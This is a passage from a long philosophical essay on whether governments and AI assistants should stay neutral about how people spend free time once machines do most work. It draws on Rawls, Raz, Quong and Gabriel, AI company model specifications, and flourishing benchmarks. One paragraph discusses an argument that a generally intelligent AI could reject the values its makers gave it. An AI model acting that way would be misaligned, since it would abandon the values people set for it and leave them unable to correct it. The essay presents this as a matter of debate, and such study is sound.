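Some burdens would probably remain. People might still have to serve on juries, look after their parents and oversee the machines. Those who did these things could fairly complain about a surfer who never took a turn. But a few weeks of service a year would satisfy them, and he could surf for the rest of the year. Reciprocity would then be a reason for something like jury duty, but no longer for a working life.

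The long period when machines do only some of the work is harder to judge. A nurse on night shifts can reasonably resent healthy people who live on her taxes. But if there are more applicants than jobs, someone who stays at the beach leaves a job for a person who wants it. In *The Duty to Work* (2018), Cholbi argues that most people in rich countries already have no duty to work based on reciprocity, because economic conditions there don't meet the requirements for one.

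People might remain hostile to the surfer even when he no longer burdens anyone. Boncheva (2023), in *Why Surfers Should Not Matter*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that a basic income indulges the lazy "at the expense of others who need assistance". Abundance would remove that expense, leaving only the objection to laziness. If people still wanted the surfer to get a job, they would have to argue that idleness is bad for him, and a neutral state could not act on that argument.

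### Raz: freedom needs good options

A perfectionist state may act on a view of what makes a life good. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, was both a liberal and a perfectionist. *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, by his former student Wall, describes this combination as unusual. Raz thought that the state should help people to live autonomously, which requires good options as well as freedom from interference.

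In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and has enough food to survive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. He doesn't have to work and nobody gives him orders, yet he is hardly in charge of his life. People with a basic income and endless entertainment would have far more choice than he does. But Raz cared about how different and worthwhile the options are, and he remarked that a choice among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice.

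Many good options exist only because other people keep them going. Nobody can be a surgeon without a hospital, or sing in a choir alone. If machines ended surgery as a career, Raz's view would give the government a reason to help people develop other demanding activities. It could subsidize these activities without forcing anyone to take part. It could also discourage worthless pursuits, since Raz thought bad options add nothing valuable to a person's autonomy.

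Raz's perfectionism doesn't have to favor work. He believed that there are many good ways to live and that some of them cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted form of neutrality that fits this belief, in which the state should support two ideals evenly if each has followers and neither is better than the other. A perfectionist who thinks that neither a potter's life nor a surfer's is better could be neutral between them and still favor both over a life spent at slot machines. But the state would have to be right that the gambler's life is worse, and some gamblers would disagree.

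### Quong: why not just give people the money?

Jonathan Quong, a follower of Rawls, attacks this view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He defines his position by answering no to two questions, which Colburn quotes in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (2012): whether liberalism must rest on an ideal of a worthwhile life, and whether the state may promote activities because they are valuable in themselves. According to Cerovac's *An overview of Liberalism Without Perfection* (2014), Quong's main objections concern autonomy, paternalism and legitimacy.

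A subsidy for choirs could threaten autonomy even though nobody has to join. Taxpayers have to fund it, and it influences people by making singing cheaper, not by persuading them that singing is good. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls such influence manipulative. Perfectionists reply that every government changes what people want and what things cost, and that doing so on purpose makes people no less free than doing so by accident. This reply is partly right, but people often resent being steered on purpose, even slightly.

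Quong's charge of paternalism is harder to answer. A government that spends $500 per person on choirs could give everyone $500 instead. If it refuses because people would waste the money on beer, it is treating adults as poor judges of their own lives. Perfectionists reply that everyone makes mistakes and that it is no insult to say so. A better reply is that some activities depend on other people taking part. A woman cannot buy a choir with $500 if the other singers stay at home, so the state may be paying for something she wants and cannot get on her own. That would justify support for choirs, clubs and festivals, but not for serious novels, which she can buy herself.

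The objection about legitimacy is that a state needs reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and claims about the good life don't qualify. Critics point out that people disagree just as much about justice, which the state has to enforce anyway. Quong replies that people who disagree about justice at least share the belief that citizens are free and equal, while those who disagree about the good life may share no starting point. The surfer debate partly supports him, since Van Parijs and White both begin from liberal equality. But people who think surfing is a waste of time will more easily see the surfer as a freeloader, so it is hard to separate views about justice from views about the good life.

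### Does neutrality favor individualists and consumers?

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others, and that Rawls's ideal society has a strong individualist bias. Suppose a state gives each of a hundred villagers $20,000 a year. Those who want to travel or buy clothes can do so at once. Others want a village where everyone eats together and celebrates the same feasts, but they need their neighbors to stay, and the money makes it easier for those neighbors to leave. Raz feared that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture".

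Rawls accepted that a just society will cause some ways of life to die out, but he denied that this is necessarily unfair to their followers. He saw no democratic way to save a way of life that can't keep its members when they are free to leave. He thought neutrality would be unjustly biased only if unjust conditions caused individualist ways of life to crowd out religious and communal groups or to be the only ones to survive. He thought many traditions do well in free societies. He also asked little of religious groups that want to live apart from the modern world. Their children should learn their legal rights and become able to support themselves, but schools needn't teach them to value individuality.

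An unconditional income could also help such groups. A religious commune whose members no longer needed outside jobs would find it easier to keep to itself, and its schools would have less reason to prepare children for the labor market.

Rawls's reply is weaker when people lose a communal life that most of them wanted. Each villager might prefer that everyone eat at the common table, yet stay home once only six people turn up. Few then get what they wanted, though nobody has been unjust. Dworkin thought that a society's culture should grow out of the free decisions of millions of people and that majorities should not impose it. But the villagers' free decisions also left the common table nearly empty. If a few companies influence most of these decisions, a hands-off state may not leave people as free as Dworkin hoped, which is one reason to ask about the neutrality of AI systems too.

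### Four policies

Governments could respond to the loss of work with a basic income, a guaranteed job for everyone who wants one, payments to volunteers or a shorter working week. Whether each is neutral depends on why the government adopts it.

| Policy | Neutral in aim if the government wants to | Neutral justification | Justification that takes a side | Whom it favors in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
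| Basic income | Give people means for their own plans | Everyone has a claim to shared resources | Leisure is better than work | People who want time more than money |
| Job guarantee | Help people who can't find a job | Everyone should have a fair chance to earn | Work gives life dignity | People who want to be employees |
| Subsidized volunteering | Meet needs that the market neglects | Housebound people need meals | Helping is a better hobby than television | People who like joining groups |
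| Shorter working week | Share out scarce jobs | Everyone should have access to work | Families matter more than careers | People whose friends are free at the same time |

Basic income comes closest to neutrality because people can spend it on nearly any plan. It still favors leisure, since it makes working less necessary, and recipients in the American trial did work slightly less. As long as machines don't produce the money, someone also has to earn it. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) examines how Van Parijs combined basic income with a strong work ethos, which would keep people productive enough to pay for it. A state that promotes this ethos is not neutral, because it teaches everyone to look down on people who choose not to work, even as it supports them. Machines could remove the need for the ethos, but cash would still help people buy things more than it would help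 them find company. Chan and colleagues think money alone isn't enough for this kind of reason, and they propose a mix of civic roles, volunteering and public jobs.

A job guarantee is harder to defend neutrally. According to Cholbi's entry on work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Elster supported one because he thought work essential to self-realization. That is a view about the good life, and Pope Francis's reason for preferring work to aid is too. Althorpe argues in *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity* that any liberal who wants to give meaningful work a place in justice has to show that this doesn't unfairly favor some people's idea of the good. This becomes harder to show as machines improve. If a guaranteed job costs the state $30,000 a year and produces nothing that anyone needs, a surfer can ask why he isn't offered the $30,000. A government could be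 neutral by offering everyone a choice between the job and the money, but the job would mean less to some people once they knew they could have the money without it.

To pay volunteers, officials must decide what counts as helping. Van Parijs defines work much as Cholbi does, but he specifies that the benefit must lie outside the activity itself (*Van Parijs Citations*, For Work / Against Work). Coaching a children's football team would qualify, but kicking a ball around with friends would not. Many ultra-Orthodox men, however, believe that their study sustains the world. If officials pay them as volunteers, they endorse a religious claim, and if they refuse, they treat it as false or at least irrelevant. Officials could pay only for benefits that nearly everyone recognizes, such as meals and lifts to the hospital. The justification would then be neutral, but scholars and contemplatives would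 have less money than volunteer drivers.

A shorter working week for everyone can give people free time together, which is hard to arrange alone. A worker who takes Fridays off may find that all her friends are at work. If most people want more time together, a government can shorten the week for everyone without claiming that time together is better than money. It could also do so for the sake of equality. The philosopher Gina Schouten argues that a just society would regulate working time so that couples who want to share paid work and child care equally can do so. But a legal limit on hours is not neutral toward a scientist who wants to spend seventy hours a week in her laboratory. A right to refuse long hours would leave her free to work them, but if enough of her colleagues also stayed late, the people who went home at four might still fall behind at work and find nobody free for dinner.

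## Should AI be neutral about how people live?

Philosophers developed the case for neutrality with governments in mind, so it may not apply to AI assistants. When a government shortens the working week by law, everyone has to live with the result, whereas an assistant can only suggest going home at four, and the user can ignore it or switch to another assistant.

Part of Rawls's argument for neutrality clearly doesn't apply to AI. He was concerned with political power, which citizens can't easily escape, whereas people can ignore a chatbot without being punished. A state that subsidizes choirs taxes even people who hate singing, but those people can cancel their subscriptions to an assistant that recommends choirs.

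The charge of paternalism also applies to AI companies, because a company can treat adults as poor judges of their own lives just as a government can. An assistant can also influence people in ways that governments mostly can't. If a ministry puts up posters praising volunteering, everyone sees the same posters and newspapers can mock them. An assistant may advise one man several times a day, in private, in words that fit his mood. If he doesn't notice that it keeps steering him toward clubs, he has no reason to switch to another assistant.

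A few companies also supply AI to a great many people. More than a billion people use AI systems such as chatbots each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), and Google's AI search summaries reach over two billion. A priest who thinks every widower should volunteer influences one parish, but an assistant with the same default would give that advice to widowers around the world. The case for neutral AI therefore depends more on reach and privacy than on force.

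### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if one were, its supporters could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, for the reasons Rawls gave. Building it into AI would impose it on people who disagree, and he fears that this could lead to domination because the technology is powerful. He borrows his methods for finding fair principles from political philosophy and acknowledges that philosophers designed them for the state.

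People may already agree on some principles. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which some support because they think life is sacred and others because rights have helped to prevent harm. But the most widely accepted rights only forbid things, such as violence. Rights to education or health care would give an AI more guidance but have less support. He also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. An assistant could respect all five principles whether or not it urged people to get jobs.

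Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want humans to be able to control it. He doesn't discuss free time, but the veil seems to support tolerance of different ways of life without clearly requiring AI to say nothing about them. Someone who might turn out to be a monk or a surfer would hardly agree to an assistant that nags everyone to find work. But she might also turn out to be a girl who grows up with an endless supply of shows, and she might want the assistant to mention at least once that there are other ways to live.

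Developers could also try to add up what everyone wants. This can fail even with three people. Suppose they rank work, worship and games as ways to spend a free day:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Work | Worship | Games |
| Bilal | Worship | Games | Work |
| Carla | Games | Work | Worship |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer work to worship, two prefer worship to games, and two prefer games to work. Whichever one an AI assistant recommends, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel notes that economists have proved more general results of this kind. Following a clear majority creates a different problem, because an assistant that adopted the common American view that people need jobs would tell a Torah scholar to look for work.

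### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, published at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Stray (2025) proposes a test that developers could run, which he calls "maximum equal approval". Under this test, an AI asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, as long as the same percentage approves on every side. People can approve of an answer that they disagree with or wouldn't have written themselves.

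Suppose a woman asks whether people need work to live well. The approval figures here are made up:

| Draft answer | Approval among people who think work is essential | Approval among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses the deaths of Danish men after their workplaces closed | 80% | 25% |
| Stresses how contented retirees are | 25% | 80% |
| Covers both and explains why the groups differ | 60% | 60% |
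| Says only that it is a complex question | 30% | 30% |

Under Stray's test, the best draft is the one that covers both groups. Every fact in the one-sided drafts could be true, so Stray thinks asking an AI for accuracy or objectivity isn't enough. He bases the test on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, so it doesn't imply that the views are equally good.

Stray also rejects the idea that an AI should never change anyone's mind. A company could train a model to avoid doing so by penalizing it whenever people's opinions moved, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep those opinions where they were. An assistant can't realistically be neutral in its effects, any more than a law can.

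He concedes that on the most divisive questions, perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of even the best answer, because partisans tend to see careful balance as bias. Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Wikipedia's editors have the same problem with fringe views, and his test is partly an attempt to quantify their neutrality policy.

The test fits personal advice less well than politics. An assistant could describe five views of the good life so fairly that the followers of each approved, and still leave a man with no idea how to spend his day. Those followers' approval also matters less for personal advice. Voters on both sides of a dispute have to live under the same law, so each side has a stake in how an AI describes it, but how one man spends his day affects hardly anyone else.

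### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Leo XIV told developers in *Magnifica Humanitas* that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity. If he is right, a company can't avoid taking sides by leaving values out. An assistant that first asks a man with a free week what he enjoys starts where a hedonist would. Asking who could use his help is closer to Luther's approach, and asking what he hopes to achieve is closer to Bradford's. Even a blank text box that waits for instructions suits people who already know what they want.

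Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can align an AI from a "view from nowhere", even with rules that seem to concern only safety. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb. But the same model may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently, which some people consider a serious wrong. By helping, it follows one view of what counts as harm.

There is also some evidence that models influence people when nobody intends it. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people discuss politics with several AI models. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, yet people of all political leanings became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. But the researchers had asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the result is weak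 evidence about a model instructed to be balanced.

The best reply is that neutrality comes in degrees. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts that perfect neutrality is impossible, for both theoretical and technical reasons, but argues that approximations are practical and worthwhile. It offers eight methods for approximating neutrality, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the wider AI ecosystem. People already accept this reasoning about judges. Every judge has opinions, but a judge who hears both sides is still better than one who hears only one. Likewise, an assistant that asks a man whether he is religious is more neutral than one that tells him to go to Mass. Leo XIV's remark is a good reason for companies to be open about their vision of humanity, but not a reason for them to promote it.

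Tasioulas (2022), who debated the value of games with Hurka, raises a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He argues that people who point to reasonable disagreement must still take a stand on what is true in ethics. How to respect people who disagree is itself an ethical question. Gabriel's search for fair principles starts from the moral belief that people are free and equal, which some traditions have rejected.

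Gabriel could answer, as Quong does, that this belief is a better starting point than a theory of the good life. That seems right, but it is a defense of a liberal kind of neutrality. A company that adopts this neutrality should tell users who don't share the belief that it has done so, and not tell them that its assistant has no values.

### Would a neutral assistant be a good one?

Even if neutrality were possible, it might be a poor goal. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think developers have focused too much on preventing harm. They compare this with the last century of psychology, when psychologists learned a lot about mental illness but much less about what makes a life good. They propose "positive alignment", meaning AI that is safe and also actively supports flourishing.

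An AI that causes no visible harm and does only what people tell it to may not be ideal. When people hire a doctor or a lawyer, they want someone who knows more than they do and will warn them about a mistake, but who leaves the final choice to them. Satisfying people's immediate preferences can also work against them, because many people prefer flattery to the truth and a quick answer to understanding.

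The comparison with doctors is less helpful for free time than for illness. A patient with a broken leg and her doctor agree on what counts as recovery, but a man and his AI assistant may disagree about what counts as a good month, and the assistant knows much less about good lives than surgeons know about legs. A patient can also get a second opinion or complain to a medical board. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who would be accountable if an AI that promotes flourishing failed, but they don't claim to have an answer.

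Measuring success is also difficult. One proposed test is whether an AI helps people finish a task while building the skills to do it alone next time. That is sensible for a math tutor, but as a general test of flourishing it favors people who value competence. A hedonist could ask why anyone should learn to cook without help if help will always be available and dinner tastes the same.

Tasioulas rejects neutrality between preferences for a different reason. He points out that people's preferences may be prejudiced, badly informed or an adaptation to oppression, and he thinks ethics is about what we should want. In his view, a person's wellbeing consists mainly in successfully engaging in valuable pursuits, so a government could not provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He doubts that a basic income would make up for the loss of work unless art, friendship, play or religion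 could give most people the active fulfillment that a job can.

This is one view of wellbeing among several, and a company that built it into an assistant would be taking sides against everyone who is content to watch television. Tasioulas also gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on doubt about what is good. He thinks values are often too different to rank, so teaching may suit someone better than surgery even though no single profession is best for her. People develop their characters by choosing among such options, and they would lose that opportunity if an assistant always chose for them, even if it never chose badly.

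Paternalism would be a problem even for an assistant with excellent judgment, because people may reasonably resent having someone else manage their lives. The assistant's judgment may also be wrong. Suppose assistants persuade fifty million people to give up some of their entertainment for clubs and classes, and a fifth of them become unhappier as a result. One piece of advice would have made ten million people worse off. A bad doctor harms his own patients, who can be compared with other doctors' patients. If nearly everyone got the same advice, researchers would have few people left for comparison, and the mistake would be harder to find.

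Laukkonen and colleagues share much of this worry. They write that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They cite China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. They want people and communities to decide for themselves what their AI should promote, and they distinguish guidance a user has agreed to from goals someone else sets for them. This makes their proposal much easier to accept, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do for someone who hasn't decided anything.

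Some philosophers doubt that anyone could permanently set an advanced AI's values. In the podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, Blackman presents Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen's argument that an AI with general intelligence would also have the capacities needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it. This would be as much a problem for a neutral assistant as for a partisan one, since either could abandon its values. The argument therefore doesn't support promoting flourishing over neutrality, though it might be a reason not to let one AI guide millions of lives. A possible reply is that an AI free to reject its values may still be unlikely to do so, just as most people brought up to be honest don't become thieves, though they are free to.

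### One request, five assistants

Suppose a thirty-year-old man lives comfortably on a public dividend, a regular payment to every citizen, and spends his days on shows and games that AI generates to his taste. One evening he asks his assistant to plan his next month and gives no further instructions.

Gabriel distinguishes between aligning an AI with a person's instructions, intentions, observed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. These could all differ here. The man asks for a schedule, but he may mean that he wants a change, since someone content with his days has less reason to ask for a plan. His habits suggest that he wants more shows. He might want to play in a band if he knew what it was like, and sleep may matter most for his health.

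Developers could build the assistant in at least five ways.

| Design | What guides the assistant | The man's month |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | His request and his habits | A calendar of new shows and games, with breaks for meals |
| Balanced adviser | A fair range of views | Five sample months to choose from: a course, volunteering, a religious retreat, a part-time job, or more of the same |
| Promoter of a thin shared good | Things nearly everyone values, such as health and agency | Most of his shows, plus a daily walk, a regular bedtime and two dinners a week with friends |
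| Guide to his own goals | What he says he wants from his life | A question about the coming year, then a plan that fits his answer |
| Tradition's own assistant | The teaching of a community he has chosen | In an Aristotelian version, a choir, a course in astronomy and much less television |

**The instrument** is neutral when a user asks for something definite, such as a list of this week's new series, because it adds nothing of its own. But this man has asked an open question, and the instrument has to rely on his past behavior to answer it, so it favors the life he already leads. Gabriel warns that behavior is a poor guide to what is good for people, because they may be addicted or may have learned to expect little. A liberal who agrees with Dworkin about the man with his beer and television would still defend the calendar. A hedonist would object only if the man could enjoy himself more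 some other way. Aristotelians would object most, because this man has done nothing he needs to recover from.

**The balanced adviser** treats him as someone who can weigh reasons and at least tells him that the other months exist. Raz would probably object that it has to present a worthless month as respectfully as a good one. It is also less balanced than it looks, because somebody has to pick five months out of thousands, and status quo bias may lead the man to choose his present life over four unfamiliar ones.

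**The promoter of a thin good** can appeal to fairly wide agreement. Gabriel thinks most people accept some core elements of wellbeing, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues list values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships, agency and making sense of one's life. A walk or a dinner is also easy to try and to stop.

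But they admit that not everyone accepts even these values, and that people who do may interpret them very differently. A Christian hermit would fail the test of two dinners a week. Other believers could complain that the plan covers the man's heart and friendships but leaves out God. A liberal would point out that the man never asked about his bedtime. The goods can also conflict. If he says he would rather stay up and watch, the assistant has to choose between his health and his agency. Most liberals would want it to favor his agency, at least when the harm is small, and then this design does little more than make suggestions.

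**The guide** is closest to what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by guidance that a user has agreed to. Suppose the man says he would like to play the guitar at his sister's wedding in the autumn. The guide schedules forty minutes of practice before the first show each day. On the second Thursday, he tells it to skip the practice. It could remind him of the wedding once and then do as he says, and it should let him drop the goal. Otherwise, a goal he set in a hopeful mood would bind him even after he changed his mind.

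Perfectionists would object that the guide helps with any goal, however poor, and would even draw up a timetable for watching every episode of an endless series. Critics of desire theory would add that ten years of entertainment have helped shape what he says he wants. Religious writers might object to setting goals for the month at all, since Pieper's kind of leisure is hard to schedule and Leo XIV didn't want people to treat themselves as projects.

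**An assistant built for one tradition** can give much fuller advice, because it doesn't have to please everybody. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which communities write their own rules and add them to a general model. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Such a market is also a way to approximate neutrality, since a range of assistants could be fair to many views even if each took a side.

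*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a set of rules based on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under these rules, an assistant should judge each instruction instead of simply obeying it, "redirect when a better end is available", and resist being shaped by approval or usage figures. An assistant that followed them might well tell the man that he had asked for the wrong month. He might welcome that from a teacher he had chosen but find it insulting from an app that came with his phone.

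Liberals would worry about people who never chose the tradition. A boy whose parents give him an assistant that teaches only their faith may not find out what else he could do, and a woman with doubts might be afraid to share them with software that her community runs. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to be free to leave or to start their own version, but someone who leaves can lose her friends. People within a tradition also disagree. An assistant that follows Jewish tradition would have to side with either Rabbi Ishmael or Rabbi Simeon on whether to combine study with work. And if the man of thirty doesn't belong to any tradition, somebody still has to decide what his assistant does by default.

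### If he doesn't know what he wants

The guide seems the best of the five for someone with a goal, because it can help him without deciding what his life is for. A believer may prefer her own tradition's assistant for the same reason, since she has already chosen what should guide her. But the man who has spent his twenties on entertainment may well tell the guide that he doesn't know what he wants from the year, because he has had little chance to find out.

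The assistant could then offer him a month of experiments, such as a week with a choir, a week helping at a food bank, a week at a monastery and a week of his usual shows. He would choose the order and could stop at any time. At the end, the assistant would ask what he missed. This would bring him closer to being one of Mill's judges and make his desires better informed, as a desire theorist would want. A hedonist could accept it too, because the man might discover something he enjoys more.

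This approach still isn't neutral, because it favors trying new things over carrying on as before, and pursuits that are rewarding straight away over those that take longer. In a week the man can find out whether he likes the people in a choir, but not what it is like to sing well, and a monk would say much the same about prayer. The child in MacIntyre's example needed candy as a reason to play chess before he cared about the game. The man may likewise need a reason to continue through the dull months, and if he has no goal or tradition to provide one, the assistant would have to persuade him that singing is worth it.

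## What do today's AI systems promote?

AI companies already have to decide how far an assistant should go in persuading people to live a certain way. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a long document about how they want their models to behave. Both companies admit that the models sometimes behave differently, so the documents are only partial evidence of what the models do.

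### Anthropic: what a person would endorse on reflection

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because they think training a model on even a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help whenever someone mentioned their feelings, it might also learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

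Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern, but the choice is theirs. Claude should also give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic. Many apps hold people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests, but Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

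Askell and colleagues consider it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A shopkeeper who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for her. If she has said she wants to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

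This test resembles the informed version of desire theory and has the same weakness. A man who has watched shows every day for ten years might reflect on his habits and endorse them, just as the orphan raised in a monastery endorses being a monk.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be good for someone. They write that people generally see flattery and isolation as harmful, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty, real connection and support for a person's growth as signs of care. This is closer to an objective list, and the mention of growth is somewhat perfectionist. Few traditions would object to honesty, but growth is more disputed. Epicurus, for example, would have seen little need for it in someone content with bread, cheese and friends.

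In one of the document's exercises, Claude is meant to imagine a thousand people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. If the message were "plan my free month", the senders might include exhausted nurses, lonely widowers and the man with his shows. A month at a monastery would suit very few of them, but asking what they want would suit nearly everyone. The exercise therefore favors caution, even when bolder advice would be better for a particular person.

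Askell and colleagues concede that Anthropic's approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions. They aim for value judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

### OpenAI: help without an agenda

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue this goal on their own. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under the Model Spec, models are instead supposed to follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the app, then the user's.

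Most of the rest are defaults that people can change. A model may adjust its tone to fit the conversation, but it should stop being objective only if someone explicitly asks it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

In a February 2025 post, OpenAI listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its principles. The company has also promised to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages model behavior that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The August 18, 2026 update mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a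 model can do.

This approach is closer than Anthropic's document to a simple desire theory combined with liberal neutrality. In the tobacco example, the model is meant to treat the entrepreneur much as Dworkin wanted the state to treat the man with his beer and television. If a user asks for a calendar of new shows, the model should presumably make one without lecturing the user.

But OpenAI still needs some view of the good to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time. A hedonist would count an evening of amusing chat as a benefit, while an Aristotelian would ask what the user needed a rest from.

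OpenAI gave the section on real-world ties the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. A user can tell ChatGPT to drop its objectivity, but even someone who is happy living in isolation can't tell it to disregard their ties to the outside world. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage human connection, but it lets developers of companionship apps give Claude a relationship persona, as long as Claude stays honest.

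### How Claude answers in practice

*Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines how its models respond to questions with no single right answer, such as whether to take a new job. The study covers 309,815 real conversations, drawn equally from three models and the twenty languages people use most with Claude. Claude labeled each conversation with the values that appeared in the responses, choosing from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then worked out which values tend to appear together, after allowing for differences in the task, topic and values that users expressed.

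The result was four axes, each running between two groups of values:

| Axis | What the two ends mean | Models furthest toward each end | Languages furthest toward each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against risk | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Arabic, English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouraging, or checking and correcting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Hindi and Arabic, English and Russian |
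| Depth or brevity | Explaining fully, or doing only what was asked | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | English, Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished answer | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 | Dutch, Indonesian |

Claude's response to a life decision can vary with the language the user writes in. If a woman says she wants to leave her job at a bank to paint, Claude is somewhat more likely to encourage her if she writes in Hindi, and to question her assumptions if she writes in Russian. Anthropic gives a similar example about a business plan. It suspects uneven training data but doesn't yet know what causes the differences. It also hasn't decided how many of them are desirable, since people who speak different languages may expect different manners.

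The differences are small. On the first axis, the averages for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If conversations follow a bell curve along the axis, a random one with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. The four axes together capture only about 15% of the variation, a limit The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also stresses. Anthropic studied its own models, with one of its own models as the judge, and has since released newer ones.

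More importantly, none of the axes represents a view of the good life. Claude could warmly praise the woman for leaving the bank or for staying, so the study shows more about Claude's manner than about what it advises.

In another project, which comes closer to measuring direction, Anthropic researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that make a model choose between values. They scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). The models' responses sometimes differed sharply. On a question about pricing, Claude Opus 4 strongly favored fair access, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasized profit. Researchers could use the same method to test how models respond when asked whether someone should turn down a promotion to have more free time.

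### Grading models on flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark measures models against an explicit account of a good life. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other Christian organizations, developed it with the firm Valkyrie Intelligence and drew on measures from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. It has 1,229 questions in seven dimensions, and other language models grade the answers. BigDATAwire published the average scores of the first 28 models in July 2025:

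| Dimension | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Finances | 81 |
| Health | 72 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Happiness | 65 |
| Character | 58 |
| Meaning | 56 |
| Faith | 35 |

No model reached 90, Gloo's threshold for excellence. The best overall was OpenAI's o3, with 72.

Gloo's list of dimensions is an objective-list theory. Gloo combines the seven scores with a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), so a very low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six dimensions and 35 in faith would have an ordinary average of 82 but a geometric mean of 79. This method assumes that a person who lacks one of these goods can't fully make up for it with the others. A hedonist would disagree, and would value happiness for itself and the other six dimensions only as ways to reach it.

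The low score for faith could mean that models discourage religion, but it could also mean that they leave it out when nobody has mentioned it. For example, a model might answer a question about grief with advice on sleep and friends. This doesn't attack religion, though a believer might find the answer thin. Subject matter also affects the scores. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*, models did best in fact-based areas such as finances and health, where answers are easier to grade than answers about the meaning of life.

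Gloo later tested 20 newer models against a Christian standard based on scripture, the historic creeds and moral teaching that Christian traditions share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* reports that every model scored lower on this standard than on the general one. Scores fell by an average of 17 points overall and 31 points for faith, and factual errors were not the reason.

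This is good evidence that the models' default answers aren't Christian, but weaker evidence that the models are biased against Christianity, because a model that tries to speak to everyone would probably lose points by any single tradition's standard. To find out whether Christians fare worse than others, Gloo would need to grade the same answers by Jewish, Buddhist and hedonist standards. It would also help to know how the scores change when users say they are Christian. Askell and colleagues want Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes clear which one applies, as when someone asks what a tarot card means, so a Christian who mentions her faith might get a very different answer.

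The ranking of models also gives a reason not to guess a model's answers from where it was made. Chinese law requires Chinese models to follow "core socialist values", but Rude Vulture's *Chinese LLMs Outperform US AI models in Christian values benchmark* reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored highest on the Christian test, and one from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, came sixth.

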